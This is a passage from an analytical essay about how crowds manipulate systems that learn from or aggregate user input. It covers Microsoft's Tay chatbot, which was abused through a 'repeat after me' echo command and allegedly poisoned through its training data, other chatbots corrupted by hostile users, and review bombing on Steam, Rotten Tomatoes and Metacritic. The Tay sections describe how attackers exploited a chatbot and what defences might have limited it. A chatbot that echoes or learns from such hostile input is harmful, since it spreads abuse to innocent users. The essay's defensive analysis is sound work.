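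Microsoft was equally vague about how it built the bot. New America notes that the company described the training material only as "public data", along with text written by professional comedians. So when Tay produced an offensive sentence of its own, outsiders could not tell whether the idea came from that day's users or from the training material.

### The case that Tay only echoed

Ottenheimer (2016), in *Repeat After Me*, argues that users never taught Tay anything. In his account, a user gave the command "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that the remark looked like Tay's own. Ottenheimer calls the command a backdoor and compares it to a test card that a shop's payment terminal still accepts after the terminal has been released. He says he analysed tens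 of thousands of tweets and that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones.

The screenshots matter to Thomas's argument because they biased the evidence that reached the public. He noticed that some of the pictures in the press seemed to come from the trolls' own posts rather than the original Twitter threads. A screenshot without its thread cannot show whether a command preceded Tay's remark, and Microsoft's deletions then made this harder to check.

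Ottenheimer's figures are difficult to check too. He published a small sample of conversations, which he described as non-random, and did not say how many remarks were dictated and how many were not. He also says The Verge reached the same conclusion, but its report was more cautious. The report, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, attributes "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying and adds that some of the weirder ones came out unprompted.

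Thomas at first wrote that the command added the dictated text to Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix the phrases in later conversations. He soon withdrew this claim in an update, saying that an informal search had turned up no evidence of such reuse. Tay appeared to repeat the text once, after the prompt, and the trolls then spread it through retweets and screenshots. Thomas stressed that he had no access to Tay's code or test results.

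*Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Thomas, 2016) traces the command to ALICE, a free chatbot program that runs on explicit rules, each pairing a phrase the user might type with a reply. Thomas found a copy of ALICE's rules from 2001 with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something similar and had failed to remove an old rule.

His own test weakens that inference. When he typed "repeat after me" into an online version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. In the 2001 rule, the reply to the same phrase was a request for a proper conversation instead of word games. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. The rules show that programmers had long written such commands by hand, but not that Tay contained ALICE's code. Ottenheimer nevertheless presents Thomas's work as scientific proof.

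The timetable is somewhat better evidence. If Tay learned from ordinary chat with a time constant of one day, and the /pol/ users supplied half its input from 11:00 to 16:50, then by the formula for the exponential average, about 11% of its output should have been abusive by 16:50. At Tay's average pace, that is some 650 tweets an hour, which Thomas could hardly have missed. With a time constant of 30 days, it is only about 24 an hour, easy to overlook among 6,000. The /pol/ users' share of the input may also have been well below half. The quiet first hours are therefore evidence against fast learning from a large crowd, but slower learning could have gone unnoticed.

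### The case that Tay learned

Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that learned from conversation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" from the bot's website. Lee wrote that Microsoft had expected more interaction to teach the company more and to make the AI better and better. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each of them.

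It is unclear from these statements how quickly a conversation affected Tay's output, or for which users. If Microsoft collected conversations for weeks before training a new version on them, the first day's abuse would have had no effect on the first day's output. Tailoring speech to particular people also suggests a separate record for each user. Each record would then contain only that user's input, so a troll might make Tay abusive towards him, in public tweets, without changing how it answered other people.

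The best evidence that Tay learned from users would be an offensive reply to someone who had not asked for one. The most famous candidate came in an unremarkable conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." An account in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, also in the AI Incident Database, cites this exchange as evidence that Tay had picked up some of the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. New America cites another exchange, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up.

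The Gervais reply was clearly not dictation, but Thomas thought it looked like ordinary output from a language generator that had joined related words from a large body of text without understanding them. People argue about Hitler and atheism all over the internet, so the association could easily have been in the public data before Tay's first tweet. A system can pick up bad language from its initial training without any attack. According to a Washington Post article carried by NDTV, an IBM researcher once fed all of Urban Dictionary, a slang website, to the company's Watson system. Watson then used a crude word when answering a researcher's question, and the team had to remove the dictionary.

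The reply about the Holocaust is stronger evidence that Tay learned from trolls, since /pol/ users were likely to send it Holocaust denial. But this reply too could have come from the original data. A convincing demonstration would trace a distinctive phrase from the troll who first typed it to a later conversation between Tay and somebody else. Neither the Gervais example nor the Holocaust one identifies a troll who typed the phrase first.

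MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, makes the strongest claim that Tay learned from its users. Its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists Tay as a case of poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data. Earlier attacks on spam filters had set a precedent. According to MITRE, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and the attackers coordinated to exploit that feedback loop. They used the "repeat after me" command to skew the dataset towards racist and offensive language. Tay's conversation algorithms then began to generate such language and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users.

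This account combines the two explanations, with the echo command as the means of teaching. Thomas wrote almost exactly the same thing and then withdrew it for lack of evidence, but the claim was still in MITRE's data in July 2026. The case study's steps describe the mechanism without giving a tweet, log entry or code to support it, so its inclusion in a well-known catalogue adds little evidence to the press reports.

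Someone who said they had worked on an early version of Tay described it, in a comment to Thomas, as a search engine and not AI at all. Nobody appears to have verified this, and even if true, it would not settle the dispute. A bot that searches stored text for its replies can still be poisoned this way, but only if new messages are added to the store.

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets, as both camps accept. There is much less evidence that dictated or abusive messages changed Tay's replies to other people within 16 hours. They may have, but finding out would require Microsoft's code and logs. Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, and that still fits the public evidence.

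### If Tay only echoed

Slower learning does not stop people from abusing a copying command, because the output depends entirely on the message that follows the command. A bot that took a year to learn from its conversations would have repeated a slur just as promptly as one that took an hour. It also doesn't help if abusive users supply only a small share of the input, since one person giving the command once gets one abusive tweet, even if a million other people are chatting politely.

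Coca-Cola had the same problem in 2015, according to the Washington Post article. For an advertising campaign, its Twitter account automatically turned other people's negative tweets into cheerful pictures made of text characters. The website Gawker set up a bot that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and replied to them with the campaign's hashtag. Coca-Cola's account republished several passages before the company ended the campaign. Inertia could not have prevented this, because the software was not learning from the tweets.

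Removing the command from Tay would have stopped the dictation. Users would have lost only a small game, and Tay would have kept whatever ability it had to pick up new slang or subjects. Thomas attributes the failure to poor quality control and suspects that other leftover commands might have caused trouble if the trolls had found them. Testing for such commands before release is a different task from testing how a bot responds to rude conversation.

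Microsoft could also have checked every outgoing tweet, however it was produced. Tay had prepared responses for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. A list of banned words would have caught slurs that users dictated, but not the replies about Gervais and the Holocaust, which contain no slurs and are offensive because of what they claim. Banning the word "Hitler" would have blocked the Gervais reply, along with many sensible answers to history questions. The reply about the Holocaust would have passed even if both "Hitler" and "Holocaust" were banned, because it contained neither word. "Holocaust" appeared only in the user's question, so Microsoft would have had to check the question as well as the answer to stop that reply.

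### If Tay learned

Suppose instead that Tay had an established repertoire of acceptable replies and updated it as an exponential average, and that a crowd supplied half of Tay's input for eight hours, slightly longer than the command seems to have been public. For simplicity, assume that the share of tweets that are abusive equals the share of the repertoire that the crowd has corrupted, and that Tay keeps tweeting at its average rate of 6,000 an hour. The figures below are illustrations, since Microsoft published neither the crowd's share of the input nor any learning rate.

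| Time constant | Repertoire corrupted after eight hours | Abusive tweets an hour at that point | Halfway time for genuine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | about 850 | 17 hours |
| 7 days | 2.3% | about 140 | 5 days |
| 30 days | 0.55% | about 33 | 21 days |
| 1,000 days | 0.017% | about 1 | nearly 2 years |

A time constant of 30 days reduces the corruption to about a twenty-fifth of its level with a one-day constant, but 0.55% of 96,000 tweets is still more than 500. An error that small wouldn't be noticeable in a film's average score, but people see a chatbot's tweets individually, and a single abusive one was enough for a screenshot and a headline. Getting down to one abusive tweet an hour would take a time constant of about 1,000 days. The bot would then need nearly two years to get halfway to a genuine change in how young people talk, which is too slow for a bot that was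 supposed to keep up with them.

Slower learning would have been more useful combined with the off switch. If Microsoft had shut Tay down at the end of the eight-hour attack, the bot would have posted about 3,600 abusive tweets with a one-day time constant, 560 with seven days and 130 with 30 days. Left running, it would eventually have posted about 24,000 in every case, because memory length does not change the total. Slower learning would therefore have given the staff time to notice the attack, but to benefit from that time they would also have had to delete the crowd's input before switching the bot back on.

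These figures make slow learning look more protective than it would have been for Tay, which started with its original training data but no previous conversations with the public. Suppose that the part of its behaviour learned from users started empty. The crowd supplied half the input in the last eight of the 16 hours, or a quarter of the total. By the end, 25% of what Tay had learned from users would be hostile with a 30-day time constant, and 29% with a one-day constant. Giving the original data a large weight, like the imaginary ratings for a new product, would have brought Tay closer to the figures in the table, but as usual it would also have slowed learning from honest users.

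A review period would probably have been a better tradeoff. Microsoft could have let Tay talk freely but trained it on each day's conversations only after removing the abusive ones. Tay would have learned new slang a day late instead of taking 21 days to learn it halfway. Microsoft would have had to identify the abuse, either by reading samples or by using software like the troll detectors that researchers later developed. At Tay's pace, it would have had more than 100,000 exchanges a day to sort, and mistakes would have let some abuse through.

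### Two bots that learned from chat

Two small projects give firmer evidence of what happens when a chatbot does learn from hostile users, because their developers could inspect them. The Washington Post article describes *Bot or Not?*, a game that Anthony Garvan made in 2014. It matched each player with a random partner, and the player had to guess whether it was a person or a bot. The bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" to test it, and the bot answered with a racial slur.

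Garvan found from users' comments about the game that some players had realized the bot would eventually reuse what they told it. A handful of them had then flooded it with racist messages. The evidence that the bot learned from users is much stronger than in Tay's case, because Garvan knew how his bot worked and got the slur in reply to a neutral greeting.

A bot that chooses among stored phrases does not average them, so a handful of people could have had a large effect even if they were a tiny share of a popular game's players. If most of the phrases stored as answers to a particular greeting are hostile, the bot will usually give a hostile answer, however much polite conversation it has stored under other headings. What matters is their share of the input for that greeting. Similarly, the /pol/ users who tried to corrupt Google's abuse filter supplied nearly all the uses of their newly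 invented hashtag.

A long memory would have made Garvan's problem worse, because the bot could repeat a permanently stored phrase at any time. He at least partly solved the problem by removing the slurs and changing the game to gently mock anyone who tried to put them back. This had almost no effect on honest players, but it relied on him recognising the words.

The other example comes from a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News under the name bitshepard. His chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it, and he found from the logs that one particularly vitriolic person was responsible. He left it alone to see whether it would recover. After a few months it was much less racist, but it still produced an occasional offensive remark.

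The cold start problem would produce that pattern in a bot with a long memory, which would go wrong quickly and recover slowly. Suppose a bot weighs all its past input equally, and one hostile user supplies as much input in the first two days as everybody else combined. At the end of the second day, half of the bot's input is hostile. If that user then leaves and the others continue at the same rate, the hostile share does not fall to 10% until day 18, and it is still about 2% after 90 days.

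An update threshold might have protected both projects better. If a bot could use a new phrase only after, say, 20 different people had said it, one vitriolic person or a handful of players could not have taught it anything without creating extra accounts. The bot would also have taken longer to pick up unusual expressions from honest users, and would never have learned some of them. But /pol/ could gather a crowd large enough to pass a threshold of 20 people easily.

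### XiaoIce and the censored web

In his apology, Lee compared Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had launched in China in 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce and enjoying its stories and conversations, and that its success had led Microsoft to wonder whether a similar bot would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment". Vanian gives a lower figure, reporting that XiaoIce chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo.

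Lee did not say why XiaoIce had avoided Tay's fate, but others pointed to censorship. Vanian argues that XiaoIce learned its language from a heavily regulated web, where the authorities would probably have stopped trolls who tried to corrupt it. An article from Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who made a similar argument in Ars Technica. He wrote that users in China restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts, and that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would delete the messages.

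If that is right, XiaoIce behaved well because little of its input was hostile, regardless of how long its memory was. In the eight-hour illustration, moderators who cut the crowd's share of input from 50% to 1% would limit the corruption to about 0.3%, even with a time constant of one day. That is less than the 0.55% corruption with a 30-day constant and the crowd's share still at 50%, and genuine learning would still reach its halfway point in 17 hours.

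But the comparison can't establish the cause. XiaoIce used a different language, had a different audience and had already been in public use for almost two years. Lee also did not say how much software the two bots shared. If Tay's main fault was the echo command, XiaoIce may have lacked one. Bright himself called the explanation intuitive and left the question to researchers.

Censorship also removes honest input. A bot that never receives messages about a forbidden subject cannot learn about it, however responsive it is to other subjects. XiaoIce's halfway time might be less than a day for most new topics, but it would never reach the halfway point on Tiananmen.

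## Steam's review score and its memory, 2016 to 2019

Microsoft never disclosed whether or how Tay learned from its users. Valve, which runs Steam, was more open and explained the main changes to its review score between 2016 and 2019 in public posts. Every Steam review includes a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the score is the percentage of thumbs up. Until May 2016, each game had only one score, which covered all reviews since the game's release.

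### How labels magnify small shifts

Steam sums up the percentage in a label, such as "Very Positive" or "Mixed". In *Steam Review System*, sew2004 (2019) asked on Steam's forum how the labels worked, and another user replied with an unofficial list of cut-offs. Valve's own statements confirm the boundaries at 70% and 40%. The list starts "Very Positive" at 85%, but a third user was fairly sure that the right figure was 80%. So is Ribeiro (2026) in *Defusing the Bomb*, a dissertation on review bombing from the Federal University of Viçosa in Brazil. The table uses 80%.

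| Positive reviews | Label with few reviews | With 50 or more | With 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | Positive | Very Positive | Overwhelmingly Positive |
| 80–94% | Positive | Very Positive | Very Positive |
| 70–79% | Mostly Positive | Mostly Positive | Mostly Positive |
| 40–69% | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| 20–39% | Mostly Negative | Mostly Negative | Mostly Negative |
| 0–19% | Negative | Very Negative | Overwhelmingly Negative |

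The steps at 50 and 500 reviews stop a game from earning the strongest labels with only a few reviews, but the percentage does not account for the number of reviews. As tornmandate, who devised an alternative formula for the tracking site SteamDB, points out, sorting by percentage puts a game with one positive review above one with 48 positive and one negative.

Cut-offs make some games much easier to damage than others. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews and 71% of them are positive. A group needs 143 extra negative reviews to push it below 70% and change its label from "Mostly Positive" to "Mixed". If 79% were positive, the game would have the same label, but the group would need 1,286.

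In September 2016 Valve stopped counting reviews from people who had activated a game with a product key instead of buying it on Steam, because some developers were using free keys to generate praise. According to Steam, this changed the review labels of about 14% of games, mostly because their scores were already near a cut-off, such as the one between 69% and 70%. The rule also excluded reviews from honest customers who had bought their keys in other shops or backed a game on Kickstarter. It does not protect against a review bomb by people who bought the game on Steam.

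A game's review label can affect its sales. SiliconANGLE's *Steam user review tweak is good news for game devs* (2016) described "Mixed" or worse as essentially a death sentence for many games. According to Steamworks, the review score doesn't affect a game's visibility in the shop's algorithms as long as it is at least 40%, but Steam is less likely to feature a game with a lower score.

### A second score with a 30-day memory

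Developers who improved a bad game had reason to complain about a lifetime score. SiliconANGLE quotes Paul Johnson, co-founder of the small studio Rubicon Development, who said his company had fixed all the problems in one game and had received only positive feedback since, but that the score was still based mainly on "a version so old now that nobody can even remember it". He noted that Apple's App Store showed reviews of the most recent version.

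A game's lifetime score moves halfway to the score of its new reviews only when there are as many new reviews as old ones, so a game with more reviews takes longer to recover. Suppose a game has 6,000 reviews, 60% of them positive. Its developer then fixes it, and it starts getting ten reviews a day, 90% positive. The lifetime score takes 300 days to reach 70% and more than three years to reach 80%.

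In May 2016, Valve (2016) added a separate score for the last 30 days. In the same example, that score reaches 70% after ten days and 80% after twenty. Valve kept the lifetime score alongside it, so buyers could compare a game's recent reception with its full history. Valve also began showing recent reviews more prominently, because the reviews users had voted most helpful often described an outdated version of the game.

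The 30-day score appears only if a game has been on Steam for at least 45 days and has enough recent reviews, though Valve's post does not give the minimum number. During a game's first 30 days, the recent and overall scores would be identical. By day 45, the 30-day window has dropped the reviews from the first 15 days, so the recent score can start to show a change.

### Grand Theft Auto V and Firewatch

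The new score was also easier for a crowd to move. In June 2017, Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto V*, sent a legal demand that shut down OpenIV, a tool for modifying the game. GameSpot's *GTA 5 Players Are Angry About Mod Tool's Shutdown* counted 42,000 reviews in the previous 30 days, only 13% of them positive. The label for recent reviews had fallen to "Overwhelmingly Negative".

This crowd was also large enough to lower the game's lifetime score to 67%. PC Gamer's *OpenIV petition passes 50,000 signatures* called the resulting "Mixed" label an all-time low for the game. The fan site GTA BOOM reported a further fall to 64%, with just over 100,000 negative reviews. Those two figures imply about 280,000 reviews in total, so the 42,000 in GameSpot's count made up roughly 15% of them. The game would need about 170,000 more reviews to get back to 70% if 80% of the new ones were positive.

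The review bombing of *Firewatch* was much smaller. In September 2017 the YouTube star PewDiePie used a racial slur during a livestream, and the game's developer, Campo Santo, responded with a copyright claim to remove his *Firewatch* videos. His supporters then posted negative reviews of the game. GamesBeat reported that Steam later marked 11 to 16 September as a period with a high volume of negative reviews.

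TweakTown's *Firewatch Steam reviews drop as gamers support PewDiePie* recorded the game's scores during the protest. Only 51% of recent reviews were positive, so Steam labelled them "Mixed". Of all 25,949 reviews, 86% were positive, and the overall label was still "Very Positive".

In PC Gamer's *Firewatch is getting review-bombed on Steam*, Andy Chalk found that 43 of the 50 latest negative reviews came from people who had not played the game in the previous two weeks. This suggests that something other than playing it prompted them to write. They may still have been genuine customers, since *Firewatch* is a short game that had been out for more than a year, and many owners would have finished it long before. Chalk expected little practical harm to Campo Santo because the game had already sold more than a million copies. Valve also says on Steamworks that it has seen no correlation between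 review bombs and purchases, but it gives no figures.

### The options Valve rejected

Valve explained its view of review bombs in a post on 19 September 2017, which AN4RCHID's forum thread *review bombing* preserves in full. Valve said the score was meant to estimate how likely a buyer is to be happy with a purchase. By that standard, some complaints about a developer's politics or public statements have little to do with a game, but Valve accepted that other issues outside the game are real reasons for a player to be unhappy.

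Valve had found that scores generally recovered after a review bomb, in some cases completely. A lifetime score tends to recover simply because new reviews dilute the hostile ones, so Valve also looked at the ratio of positive to negative new reviews each week. The weekly ratio showed even more clearly that bombs were temporary and that later buyers were often as happy as earlier ones. Where a score did not fully recover, Valve believed the issue had affected later buyers too. Whether the developer had given in to the protest made little difference to the score afterwards.

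The post gives no figures for this, but *Firewatch* fits the pattern. In 2026 the tracking site Vaporlens showed 97,088 reviews for the game, 90.5% of them positive. If that count follows the same rules as TweakTown's, about 92% of the reviews since September 2017 have been positive. This is unusual. Valve says most games' scores drift slowly down even if the games don't change, because the people most likely to enjoy a game tend to buy it first.

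Only people who own a game can review it, so Valve's evidence leaves out anyone who didn't buy the game, such as people who strongly object to its copy protection. A recovery in the review score therefore shows that the people who still bought the game were happy, but they may be less bothered by the issue than those who stayed away.

Valve considered three changes and rejected them all. One was to remove the score, which would have forced buyers to read the reviews. But Valve had introduced the score because players wanted a summary, and it expected that demand to continue. Another was to lock reviews temporarily after unusual activity, as stock exchanges do with share trading. Valve was confident that a score would still fall after the lock if the problem behind the reviews really affected new customers, but it did not want to stop players from voicing their opinions.

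That objection is much weaker against another version of the lock that Valve mentioned, in which players could still post reviews for others to read, but those reviews would not count toward the score. Valve rejected this version too, but adopted something close to it less than two years later.

The remaining option was to base the score on a shorter, more recent period. Valve acknowledged that the 30-day and lifetime windows were one reason a review bomb could distort scores for so long. But a shorter window would make all games' scores fluctuate more and possibly make them less accurate, even for games that nobody had bombed.

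Valve instead kept the calculation unchanged and added a chart of positive and negative reviews over each game's lifetime. Buyers could click on a spike to read a sample of the reviews behind it. Wawro (2017), in *Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead*, quotes Valve's Alden Kroll on the decision to focus on "how potential purchasers can explore the review data". The journalist Patrick Klepek, whose article also appears in AN4RCHID's thread, objected that this relied on customers being attentive enough to look for context. PC Gamer noted that the independent site SteamSpy already offered similar graphs.

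### What a shorter window would have done

The *Firewatch* figures can be used to test Valve's reasoning about memory. If the game was getting 30 honest reviews a day, 88% of them positive, and the crowd added 650 negative ones spread evenly over the six days, the recent score would fall to 51% and the lifetime score from 88% to 86%. These inputs are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published daily counts, but they reproduce both of TweakTown's percentages.

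The table applies the same bomb to different kinds of average, with the total again in full-distortion days.

| Average | Lowest score | Days below 70% | Total, in full-distortion days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled window, 7 days | 21% | 12 | about 7 |
| Pooled window, 30 days | 51% | 31 | about 13 |
| Pooled window, 365 days | 83% | 0 | about 20 |
| Day-weighted average, 30 days | 74% | 0 | about 5 |

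Valve was right that its 30-day window prolonged the damage. With a 7-day window, *Firewatch* would have spent 12 days below 70% instead of 31. But its label would have dropped to "Mostly Negative" for eight of those days, while with the 30-day window it never fell below "Mixed". The shorter window would have roughly halved the total distortion. If Steam had used an exponential average of daily scores, shortening its memory would have left the total distortion unchanged.

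Valve was also right about fluctuation, but mainly for games with few reviews. If a game gets two reviews a day and pleases 88% of its buyers, a 7-day window holds only 14 reviews, and the score would be below 80% by chance about 23% of the time. In a 30-day window with 60 reviews, that happens only about 2% of the time. With 30 reviews a day, as assumed for *Firewatch*, the typical random error is about two points in a 7-day window and one point in a 30-day window. Valve could therefore have shortened the window for popular games without adding much noise, but their scores would have fallen further during a review bomb.

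Valve's post did not discuss giving each day equal weight in the score. In the *Firewatch* example, equal weighting would have kept the recent score at 74% or above, so the label would have fallen only to "Mostly Positive". But if most of the *Grand Theft Auto V* protest reviews arrived within a few days, it would also have reduced their effect on the score, even for buyers who wanted to modify the game.

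### Leaving out a whole period

In March 2019 Valve decided to remove off-topic review bombs from the score after all. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the announcement. A software tool checks every game for unusual review activity in close to real time, but it isn't designed to identify the cause. It alerts a team at Valve, whose members read reviews and community discussions to find out what the players are angry about. If they judge the activity to be an off-topic review bomb, they mark the period it covers and notify the developer, and Steam then leaves all reviews from that period out of the score.

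Valve calls a review bomb off-topic if its focus is something the company considers "unrelated to the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy". After long internal debates, it decided to count complaints about copy protection (digital rights management, or DRM) and changes to licence agreements as off-topic. Valve argued that these are technically not part of the game and that the general Steam player cares less about them. It added that players who do care are often willing to look more closely before they buy.

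The exclusion also applies to honest reviews, including positive ones. The Next Web's *Valve warns of collateral damage in campaign against Steam review bombs* (2019) objected that the rule would hide the opinions of players who had nothing to do with a protest. Valve agreed, but said it could not read every review and that the score would still be accurate because review bombs are temporary.

For an established game this is plausible. Excluding the six days of the *Firewatch* bomb would remove all 650 hostile reviews from the 30-day window and 180 of the 900 honest ones. The expected score would return to 88%, and the typical random error would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 points. But a game bombed in its first week would lose all the reviews from its earliest honest customers. If an update broke a game during an unrelated protest, the exclusion would also remove the bug reports from the score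 until buyers repeated them after the marked period.

In return, the exclusion ends the distortion instead of spreading it over more days, and the recent score still responds to genuine changes as quickly as before. But the review bomb counts toward the score until Valve's staff decide, and the announcement set no deadline for their decision.

Valve tried the tool on Steam's whole history of reviews and found many reasons for unusual activity. Off-topic bombs were only a small part of it. Valve chose not to apply the new rule to old cases on its own initiative. An early test came in April 2019, when players bombed the *Borderlands* games because *Borderlands 3* was going to a rival shop, the Epic Games Store. Gamereactor's *Valve counters off-topic Borderlands review bombing on Steam* reported that Valve was using the new system against the bombing. Ribeiro's dissertation shows that Steam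 marked reviews of *Borderlands 2* from 3 to 15 April as off-topic. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* gives the company's count for all of 2019.

### How well software can recognise a bomb

Ribeiro's work gives an idea of how hard it would be to automate the decision. He collected more than 103 million reviews and found 118 games that Steam had marked for off-topic activity. After checking the reviews by hand, he kept 89 as genuine review bombs and trained several models to recognise them. He divided each game's history into 30-day windows, which the models classified by how many reviews they contained, how negative the reviews were, and how their subject matter had changed.

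The best model had an F1 score of 0.67 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct, with recall, the proportion of review bombs that the model finds. It is twice their product divided by their sum. A score of 0.67 could mean that a third of the alarms are false and the model misses a third of the bombs, or that it finds every bomb but half its alarms are false.

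This is a more informative measure than accuracy because bombs are rare. In the 89 games, about 2.5% of the reviews came from bomb periods, so a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 97.5% of the reviews correctly without finding any bombs. Ribeiro's result is good enough to help people search for bombs, but Steam would make many mistakes if it relied on the same method to exclude periods automatically.

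The strongest signals of a review bomb were a change in the reviews' topics, unusual variation in their number, and a concentration of negative ones. Account checks would probably have helped less, since most participants were established and highly engaged Steam users. A detector that analyzes 30 days of reviews at once is better suited to finding past review bombs than to stopping one on its second day.

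Human judgement can also be wrong. Of the 29 marked games that Ribeiro discarded, 16 had received mostly positive reviews that seemed meant to boost their scores. These reviews may be real manipulation, but they don't fit his definition of a review bomb. Four games had much longer marked periods than the rest, some more than three years, which he considers likely labelling errors. Two had too few reviews for a bomb to make sense, including *Chicken Bomb*, which had six in total.

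In the other seven games, he could not find a consistent off-topic complaint. The negative reviews of *Tools Up!*, for instance, were mostly about the game itself, such as its lack of multiplayer. If his reading is right, Steam excluded a wave of ordinary criticism from the score. Valve does not publish its reasons for individual decisions, so it may have had evidence that he lacked. This secrecy also limits the test of his models, which could learn only from cases that Steam had already marked.

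### Who decides what buyers care about

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* observed that the whole policy depends on Valve's definition of "off topic". Under that definition, Valve can keep complaints about copy protection out of the score even when thousands of players agree that it ruins a purchase. The *Grand Theft Auto V* protest is also hard to classify, because Take-Two had not changed the game but had shut down a tool that some people considered a reason to own it.

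Valve answered that nobody loses the information. The reviews stay on the site, a notice tells visitors that the score excludes some of them, and users can tick a box in their settings to include off-topic review bombs in every score they see. If a complaint makes later buyers unhappy, their reviews will lower the score after the marked period ends. But most people who see the notice have no reason to suspect that they need to change a setting, and ticking the box restores every review bomb, including those about matters the user doesn't care about.

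The rule is also hard to reconcile with Valve's Steamworks documentation for developers, which describes reviews about business practices as "valid feedback". When moderators mark a single review as off-topic, Steam shows it less prominently but still counts it. A complaint about copy protection therefore affects the score if it is posted on an ordinary day, but not if it is posted during a protest that Valve has excluded. That makes sense as a defence against sudden distortion, but it means that a complaint can count for less because many people make it at once.

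A reader's comment on GamingOnLinux (2019) suggested letting each buyer choose which kinds of review bomb count towards the score. Valve's staff were already investigating the bombs, so they could sort them into categories such as copy protection, licence changes, jokes and politics. Someone who cares about copy protection could then count those complaints but exclude a campaign against a developer's political views. Valve would still have to choose the categories and assign each bomb to one, and users who never opened the settings would see Valve's default score.

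## Waiting periods, purchase checks and deletions on other rating sites, 2019 to 2026

Only people who own a game can review it on Steam. Rotten Tomatoes, Metacritic and IMDb, which publish user scores for films, series or games, let anyone with an account submit a rating. A group could therefore rate something that none of its members had bought, sometimes before anyone had seen it.

### Closing the page before release

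The superhero film *Captain Marvel* became a target in February 2019, weeks before it opened on 8 March. Rotten Tomatoes let users say whether they wanted to see an upcoming film and displayed the percentage who did. Fox Business' *Rotten Tomatoes disables comments as 'Captain Marvel' battles trolls before release* reported that the film received many negative comments and "not interested" votes before even preview audiences had seen it. The percentage had fallen to 27% on 46,000 votes when the site stopped displaying it, according to *Trolls Force Rotten Tomatoes to Limit Comments on New Movies* (Kan, 2019).

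In *Hello, we're making some changes*, Rotten Tomatoes announced that it would remove the "want to see" percentage on 25 February because users often confused it with the score from people who had seen the film. The site also closed comments on each film until its release. It kept a count of the people who wanted to see each film, which hostile users could not lower. Honest users lost little, since they could not yet judge the film.

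Opening a film's page to ratings only on release day sets a time threshold for updates, and a group that stays interested can wait for it. This seemed to happen with *Captain Marvel*, but the reported number of ratings was wrong. Looper's *10 Marvel Movies And TV Shows That Were Review Bombed* quotes a Hollywood Reporter count of more than 58,000 ratings within hours of the opening, with an audience score of 33%. In a statement quoted in Fandom Pulse's *Rotten Tomatoes Accused Of Deleting Negative 'Ironheart' Reviews*, Rotten Tomatoes said a bug had added votes from before the release to the displayed count. If that count included all 46,000 earlier votes, only about 12,000 people had rated the film after it opened. Rotten Tomatoes did not say in the statement whether the bug had also affected the 33%.

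### Counting ticket buyers

In May 2019 Rotten Tomatoes added a purchase check. *We're introducing Verified Ratings and Reviews* explains that the first audience score shown on a new film's page would come only from people the site could confirm had bought a ticket. Users say where they bought it, and the site looks for their email address among that seller's accounts. Readers can click to see a second score that also includes everyone else's ratings. Both scores are the percentage of users who gave at least 3.5 stars, and a film needs 60% for the favourable label.

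The purchase check reduces the group's input share by making each hostile rating cost money, but it does not make the score slower to change. Suppose 10,000 ticket buyers have rated a film and 80% of them liked it. A group needs about 3,300 negative ratings to bring the score down to 60%. At $12 a ticket, those ratings cost about $40,000, and some of that money goes to the studio the group is trying to hurt.

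The check also excludes honest viewers who bought their tickets elsewhere. At first it worked only with Fandango, the ticket seller that owned Rotten Tomatoes. Rotten Tomatoes (2019) announced that the cinema chains AMC, Regal and Cinemark planned to join later that year, but in a 2024 press release it still defined a verified rating as one from someone who bought a ticket on Fandango. Excluding other viewers biases the score only if their tastes differ from those of Fandango's customers.

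Rotten Tomatoes currently shows the verified score by default wherever it can check tickets. For all other titles, it shows a score that anyone can contribute to, whether or not they have seen the film or series, so the ticket check does not protect series made for streaming. A film can also earn a "Verified Hot" badge if it has a verified score of at least 90% and at least 500 verified ratings for a wide release or 250 for a limited one. The minimum number of ratings prevents a few early enthusiasts from securing the badge.

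### Metacritic's 36 hours

Metacritic publishes separate averages of critics' reviews and users' scores, with users scoring from 0 to 10. Sony released *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game for its PlayStation console, on 19 June 2020. GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews* (2020) reports an early user score of 3.4 from more than 5,000 ratings, compared with a critics' score of 95 out of 100. By the following month the user score was 5.5, based on more than 130,000 ratings.

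In July Metacritic began blocking user reviews of new games for a short time after release. Game World Observer reported a wait of at least two days, citing a game that came out on 7 July and opened for reviews on 9 July. But its other example, *CrossCode*, came out on 9 July and was due to open for reviews at noon the next day, 36 hours after the start of its release date. Metacritic's statement in GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games* also gave 36 hours, and Metacritic's help page still gives that rule. Films, television shows and albums have no waiting period.

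Metacritic said it wanted people to have time to play a game before reviewing it, and denied that it was reacting to any particular game. Bolding objected in *Metacritic implements a waiting period on user reviews for games* that a group would just have to wait longer to review-bomb a game.

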